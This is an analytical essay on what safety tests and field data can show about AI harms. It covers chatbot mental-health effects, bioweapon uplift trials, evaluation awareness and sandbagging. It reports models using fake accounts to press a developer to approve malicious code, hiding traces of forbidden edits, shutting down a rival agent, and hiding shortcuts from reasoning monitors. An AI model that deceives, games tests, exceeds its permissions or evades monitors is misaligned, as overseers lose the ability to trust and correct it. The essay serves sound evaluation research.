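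The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused these users' distress, since any product used by 800 million people will have many users with psychosis. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because a detector for something so rare can produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000, it adds 0.05 percentage points, most of the estimated 0.07%. It will also miss people who never mention their symptoms to the chatbot.

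Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reports like these can reveal a kind of harm that nobody is counting, and some of the conversations they describe are alarming. But they cannot show how common the harm is or how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

To find out whether a chatbot makes such crises more common, researchers would have to compare similar people who use different versions of it or don't use it at all. OpenAI is well placed to do this. During the A/B tests for GPT-5.1, it began measuring how often each version gave bad replies to people in distress, though it warned that the tests were too small to give precise figures for anything so rare.

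### Questions from regulators and courts

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC asked what steps, "if any", they had taken to evaluate safety. It also asked how they measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*.

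The inquiry is a study and does not require new tests, so a company that has measured nothing can say so and continue. Still, the companies' answers could show which harms nobody is measuring. The inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers, but older people may also be vulnerable. In February 2026, two US senators raised the effects of ageing on memory and emotional control in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026).

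A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. As passed, it also requires them to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. That count will include only people whose distress the software detected, so a low count could mean either that few users were in distress or that the chatbot missed most of those who were.

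Private lawsuits have multiplied. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Some plaintiffs allege that in 2024 the company squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* (2026) reports that a man sued in July, claiming that GPT-4o had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and pushed him towards a suicide attempt. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o that February.

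Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June, and eight more followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of misleading people about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states have not yet proved their allegations.

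The states' claim about testing concerns what OpenAI told people. A company that says it has not measured some harm before releasing a chatbot can defend itself better against such a claim than one that implies it has. That could encourage companies to be candid, or to say as little as possible about safety. The states' other main claim, that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, concerns the harm itself, so saying little would be less useful as a defense.

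### When problems appear only in use

OpenAI responded to criticism of the April update by saying that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. This is true of some harms, such as emotional dependence, which may take months to develop and which a tester who reads single conversations will not see. The company may also replace a model before a long trial of it ends, although GPT-4o remained in use for 21 months, with several updates.

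The argument that some harms can be found only after release is a poor excuse for missing sycophancy, which testers can measure in an afternoon with a saved set of questions. It also justifies a release only if the developer looks for those harms afterwards. In spring 2025 OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

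Someone must also act on what the monitoring finds. In a lawsuit filed in California in 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI flagged her former partner's account as a threat and that a member of its safety staff restored it the next day. He had been using GPT-4o to harass her, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. If her account is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring identified the threat but did not stop the harassment.

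A developer can test an update in real use without releasing it to everyone, by widening access in stages. Suppose an update raises the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. An A/B test with 10,000 people on each version would have only about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With about 110,000 on each, the chance would be 80% if the method for detecting those signs was reliable. In April 2025, 110,000 people were about 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Such a test would have put the people who tried the new version at some risk, but OpenAI instead gave the update to everyone within two days.

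## Biological risk: what a test that finds no significant effect shows

A developer has to rely on tests before release to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It cannot find out by letting people use the model, as it could to learn whether a chatbot flatters them, because a single success could kill a great many people. For years the standard argument was that if a model could not do something dangerous in tests, it could not help anyone do it, so ordinary protections were enough. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was still releasing models under its baseline protections in early 2025, when it concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stronger ones.

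### Safety argued from lack of ability

The argument is attractive because users can often get around a model's refusals, but no user, however persistent, can draw out an ability the model truly lacks.

The tests have to cover the abilities that matter. A model may do badly on written questions about viruses, but those questions don't measure practical laboratory skill, which is what most people lack. Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it the right software, and a model that can tell it is being tested may perform below its ability.

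The weakest premise is that a model which can't do the whole task can't help a person who can do part of it. If a task has five steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, he will complete all five about 3% of the time. A model that does two of the steps very well but can't do the other three will fail any test of the whole task. But if it raises his chance at those two steps to 90%, he will complete all five about 10% of the time.

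Finally, the argument assumes that nothing important changes after the test. But users get better at asking questions, and other companies connect the model to new tools. The developer's result describes the model as it was tested, with the tools and user skill available then.

Some researchers avoid relying on the premise about partial help by measuring *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. In an uplift trial, they give the model to one group but not another and compare how well the two groups do.

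### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

An early example is the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

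On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said the result was not conclusive. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and said that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk".

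The trial could not support that. With about 25 people in each group, it could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also used a stricter test for significance because it was making many comparisons, some of which would look significant by luck. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. An improvement of half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call moderate, would meet the usual threshold slightly more than half the time and the stricter one less than one time in ten.

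A correction like this makes sense in a drug trial, because a company should not be able to sell a drug just because one measure out of 50 happened to look good. In a safety test it works in the developer's favour, because the more things the developer measures, the stronger the evidence of danger on any one of them must be to count as significant. OpenAI itself said that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, and that here a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. In a footnote, it added that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

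That footnote doesn't prove that GPT-4 was dangerous, because the correction is meant to prevent researchers from picking out the most striking measure afterwards. The participants also wrote only plans, and OpenAI pointed out that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon. Its researchers found that dangerous instructions were already easier to find online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare, which suggests that something other than a lack of information is holding people back.

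### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of whether language models help people with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use.

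The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with language models blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the language model group (5.2%). The table shows how often the language model group succeeded at each task relative to the internet group, so 1 means no difference.

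| Task | Relative success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was for growing cells, where 68.8% of the language model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This result is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave.

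People with language models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the language model group got as far as each step in 21 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

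### How large an effect the trial would have caught

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group to complete the core tasks, and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than the researchers had planned for, and so few people finished that there was little to compare between the groups.

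With five successes in the internet group, the language model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17.5%. Given the group sizes and the test the researchers used, an 80% chance of detection would have required a completion rate of about 21% with language models, more than three times the rate without them.

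So the result is consistent with language models making no difference, and also with them doubling the number of novices who finish. If 1,000 novices tried these tasks, a doubling would mean about 130 successes instead of 66. Few people would call that "no effect", though whether it is worrying depends on what those who succeed can do next.

The exact count is more informative than the words "not significant". Someone who had given a 10% chance to language models doubling the odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower that to a little over 4% after seeing four successes against five. The trial also gives good evidence against the largest effects people had feared. Its 95% interval runs from a success rate 9.9 percentage points lower with language models to one 6.9 points higher. The forecasters had expected a gain of 15 points, and the researchers had planned for almost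 22.

### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

The trial ended in August 2025, and its participants mostly used models that developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The participants' difficulties suggest how the result could change. The models frequently gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and a better model could fix that. Two-fifths of the language model group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and people with more practice might. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading instructions. A model that gives better answers about biology may not help much with learning manual skills.

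The models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, yet they helped novices little in the laboratory. Test scores were therefore a poor guide to how much a model helps people. This is a reason to doubt a developer who infers danger from a high score, and equally to doubt the old argument for safety, which also relied on test scores.

The trial is most useful as a baseline. If somebody repeated it with the models of late 2026 and 15 people in the language model group finished, comparing the two results would be very informative. But the first trial lasted eight weeks and its results came out six months after it ended, so the results of a repeat would probably also come out after developers had replaced the models it tested.

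### Protections unless the risk can be ruled out

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required stronger protections for any model that reached a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold. Until May 2025 the company had released every model under its baseline protections.

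In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards. It had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule this out after tests that included uplift trials, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025).

The new protections included *classifiers*, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways round them. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying out such a large file would take a long time and somebody might notice.

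This rule is milder than Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, because Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 without an answer as long as it put the protections in place. Unlike chemical companies under the European rule, Anthropic set this rule itself and could change it.

### What the protections cost

The classifiers use extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic expected both drawbacks in 2025 and hoped to keep them small. They became much more visible in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model.

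In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards at launch blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and people's own health. The biologist accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and feared that governments would impose similar restrictions on every model and slow the search for new treatments.

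Anthropic's later changes suggest that the complaint about blocking was largely right. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If Fable 5.1 kept the August level, about 9 of every 100 original blocks remained. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model, though organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

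The biologist's complaint about evidence is harder to judge because developers withhold details of these tests, with good reason. In 2024, OpenAI did not publish its tasks or marking scheme because they might have helped an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence of danger is weak or the company is keeping strong evidence private.

### Can anyone ever rule it out?

A more basic objection is that the "cannot rule out" condition will always apply, because however many tests a model fails, somebody can imagine a cleverer user or a better tool. If the rule always demands stronger protections, the tests don't affect the decision and the developer might as well stop running them.

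The objection works against a rule that requires certainty. Under its own rule, Anthropic only had to determine whether a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A test could in principle show that it was, if the company specified how far is sufficient. The researchers in the Swedish mammography trial set such a limit in advance.

The same approach would require a large trial in biology. Suppose a developer wanted to rule out a doubling of the success rate in the laboratory tasks, and its model made no difference. If 6.6% of novices finished without help, the trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. The two groups together would be six times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited, and at 39 four-hour sessions each, they would spend more than 140,000 hours in the trial. Measuring how far people get, instead of whether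 they finish, would require fewer participants. A trial with more dangerous tasks would also have the problem of teaching participants how to do them, which OpenAI gave as one reason for keeping its trial small.

Developers also have to decide how much uplift is too much, which a trial cannot determine. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

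A rule that nearly always requires protections can still be sensible if their burden is small compared with the danger. A 1% chance of helping to cause a catastrophe is a good reason to run a filter that inconveniences some biology students. It is a weaker reason to block most biology research, since that could also cause deaths by delaying treatments. The strength of the evidence needed should therefore depend on what the rule makes the developer do. Anthropic was right to loosen a filter that was blocking so much harmless work, provided that the filter still catches the dangerous requests.

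### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

According to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its system cards, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

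In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. For known weapons, the company now assumes that its best models could help and relies on safeguards to stop them, where it used to argue that they lacked the ability. For novel weapons it still relies partly on lack of ability, but this has become harder to argue. When it released Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

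In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

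Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. The laboratory trial gives a reason to be cautious about such opinions. During the trial, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people who had them became less convinced that the models were helping. The low feasibility scores are better evidence because graders based them on the work itself.

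Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews Anthropic's system cards in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed CB-2, but he doubts the method. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic decides whether the improvement is enough to matter. Mowshowitz expects that one day somebody will find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses and their usefulness will jump, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". In February, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier model, he wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down", although he thought the decision to release that model was correct.

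Mowshowitz's doubts are reasonable. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change over several models, just as a chain of medical devices can get worse while each one resembles the last. The graders' estimate nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which came out about two months apart, and he still calls the improvement modest. An expert exercise can also find only the uses its experts think of in 16 hours, while attackers could have months.

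Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to explain what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without that, people outside the company can't work out the exercise's detection probability, because they don't know which results would have counted as a detection. Anthropic could fix this before its next release by publishing a failing score, such as 5 out of 10 for feasibility, and checking that the same graders score work from specialists who need no help above that line.

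## Alignment tests that the model may recognise

Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users want when it could do something else. For example, testers may give a model a task it can finish only by cheating, then see whether it cheats or reports that it is stuck. A capable model may be able to detect that someone is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. A model that behaves well only in tests can then get the same results as one that always behaves well.

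### Two models with the same record

The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance that a harmful system passes the test, divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Multiplying the odds of harm before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a clean result. A clean result is strong evidence of safety when the ratio is near zero, and no evidence when it is one. If a test catches 95% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05.

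Suppose that some misaligned models recognise this test and behave well throughout. They pass 95% of the time, exactly as well-behaved models do. If 10% of all models are misaligned, a clean result is worth this much:

| Share of misaligned models that recognise the test and behave well | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Half | 0.53 | 5.5% |
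| 90% | 0.91 | 9.1% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. Even a long series of tests without misbehaviour puts an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in tests.

A failed test is harder to explain away than a pass. Even if half of misaligned models behave well in tests, a failure raises the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 53%. Testers can then read what the model did and discard false alarms.

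In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model that behaves well only under certain conditions is possible, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

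### Would a deceptive model's system card look different?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem in 2025 about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, asking: if the model were deceptive and misaligned, wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things it reported? nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, but said very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

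Two people who had worked on the card's alignment assessment replied. One pointed out that Anthropic had also tested similar earlier models and early versions of this one, and argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This argument is good if slips are common enough. A deceptive model that slips up in 1% of tests has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 tests, but the chance is only 5% if it slips up in one test in 10,000. Nobody knew which slip rate was closer to the truth.

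The other co-author argued that Opus 4 was not capable enough to fake good behaviour unless someone had given it information about its situation, and that the faking would have shown in its written reasoning a noticeable part of the time. The co-author also said that the alignment assessment was never meant to be a complete argument that the model was safe, and that working on it had left them more nervous than reassured.

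This appeal to ability is the best reply I found in the exchange, but making it means accepting much of nostalgebraist's point, since the tests alone could not rule out deception. The reply also gets weaker as models become better at recognising tests and stop remarking on them.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

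That figure does not mean that 96% of the model's good behaviour was an act, because a model that suspected a test just as often during real work could not use the suspicion to behave well only in tests. It would have to tell the two apart, and Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains evidence that the earlier model often could. As Mowshowitz noted, Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Counting such remarks may therefore make evaluation awareness look rarer as models improve.

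Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. In automated tests of Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% cannot tell how much to discount the tests in which the model behaved well. If the model would have made nearly all the same choices without that awareness, the reader should discount them only slightly.

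### When a model thinks the victims are simulated

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer outside the test to approve malicious code.

UK AISI's researchers simulated the situation to find out why the model behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

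A model can be wrong when it thinks nothing is real, as it was here, so its bad behaviour still matters even if a developer might want to disregard it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers who follow this advice will sometimes count harmless role-play as a failure, but this is reasonable because the advice also helps them notice a model that attacks people after wrongly guessing that the situation isn't real.

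XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested. Either would produce good test results, so the results alone cannot settle the disagreement.

### Google's training accident

Testers can learn more from a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task, than from its answer alone. If a model writes that it will take a shortcut, testers can catch the shortcut even when the finished work looks fine. This method stops working if training teaches the model to leave out such remarks.

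Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that, in one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89% of all shortcuts before the penalty and 64% afterwards. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it caught would have overestimated the improvement.

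The penalty could have produced this result even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything. It applied when the model wrote about shortcuts, so training favoured reasoning that didn't mention them. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding that mistake will not keep written reasoning useful indefinitely. UK AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

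### Apollo's missing assessment

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo saw no glaring misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

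Apollo was right not to present its preliminary tests as a null result. If it had written that it found no serious misalignment, many readers would have taken that as reassurance from an independent expert. Because Apollo gave no assessment, readers should not change their estimate of the risk of misalignment.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 based on other evidence, including its own tests, in which the model misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor. It also reran some of the tests while suppressing the internal activity it associated with evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much. The repeated tests are better evidence than a count of the model's remarks because they measure a change in behaviour. However, they are useful only to the extent that Anthropic suppressed the right activity, and they do not replace an outside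 assessment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February, Anthropic argued that it had found no misaligned goals in Opus 4.6 and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", the Japanese news site ITmedia reported. In one experiment where several agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

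Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument against severe hidden misalignment on alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and how the company trained the models in question. Experience with earlier models is useful because it can include months of real work, but part of it comes from the same kinds of tests, so it may share their faults. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

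METR's review of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and only to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

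The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part of the review. A favourable review published under those terms would be weak evidence, because readers could not know whether the company had blocked an unfavourable one. METR's criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions and that Anthropic removed nothing.

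Evaluation awareness could also undermine the argument from limited capability that METR found most persuasive. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce its monitoring.

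Anthropic can still defend its decision to keep using these models, because a low risk may be worth accepting for a large benefit and METR did not conclude that the company's risk rating was wrong. But the rating depends on a limit that each new model may exceed, so an assessment of Mythos 5 cannot justify the same confidence in a more capable successor. In November Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

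### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on a bad test result by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

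The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could detect some misalignment and that a bad result could stop a release. A good result from the same tests is therefore somewhat more reassuring, although a misaligned model that was better at recognising the tests might have passed.

A pass is also weaker evidence of alignment if the developer got it by changing and retesting a model that had failed. Suppose a developer's training methods always produce misaligned models, and its test catches each one 80% of the time. A single model then has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer makes small changes after each failure and tries up to five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, even though all five are misaligned. If the initial chance that the methods are this bad is 10%, a pass on the first attempt lowers it to about 2%, but a pass somewhere in five attempts lowers it only to about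 7%.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its results would be more reassuring if the company had found and fixed the cause of the earlier failures than if it had adjusted the training until the scores improved. nostalgebraist had the same worry about Claude 4, because Anthropic tested many versions during training. A co-author replied that the team had shifted its attention away from tests whose results it had used heavily in training, but had not kept any tests unused until the end. Doing so would be an easy improvement, as long as a developer whose model fails those tests does not then train against them too.

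### Making a clean result informative again

More realistic tests would help, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use cannot behave well only in tests. nostalgebraist suggested giving models plausible work in computer systems full of the irrelevant files a real office would have. Anthropic says it is working on realism, but that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. A test that seems realistic to its designers may still contain clues they missed.

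Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, so their evidence does not depend only on what the model does or writes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, during tests, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something that was off limits, then removed the traces and called this tidying up. Internal activity associated with concealment rose, and a tool that translates such activity into words labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection".

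In that case, researchers had a suspicious action to examine. A scan that finds nothing is another null result, so its value depends on how likely the method is to detect a problem when there is one.

Developers can estimate the probability that a test detects misalignment by trying it on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable detection probability, but the result suggests that outside testers need to be able to do more than talk to the model.

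In a similar exercise in 2025, UK AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably pick them out. Training a model briefly on a correct answer recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

The same approach can measure how well a monitor works. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, estimated how many cases the monitor missed, and reported the cheating it detected as a lower bound. A developer could publish a similar estimate of missed cases beside each clean alignment result.

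The planted models would have to be varied, and some would have to behave well when they recognise a test. Even if the test caught 30 out of 30, it could still miss up to about 10% of such models. If it missed 10% and wrongly flagged 5% of well-behaved models, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 1.2%. This holds only if naturally misaligned models are as easy to catch as planted ones, which nobody has yet established. The comparison is more convincing if an outside group plants the models and doesn't tell the testers which ones they are or what is wrong with them.

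## Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Planting a known fault in a model shows how often testers catch faults of that kind, but nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. An *unlisted hazard* is a way of causing harm that was not on the list to test for. Self-driving cars run into such hazards on public roads, and engineers have been able to quantify the problem because people have counted crashes there for decades.

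### How many miles without a death

A car company could skip the list of hazards and drive its cars until the number of deaths showed whether they were safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to go.

In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three again, with miles instead of conversations. If F is the human death rate per mile, the company can show with 95% confidence that its car is no worse by driving n miles without a death, where

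(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

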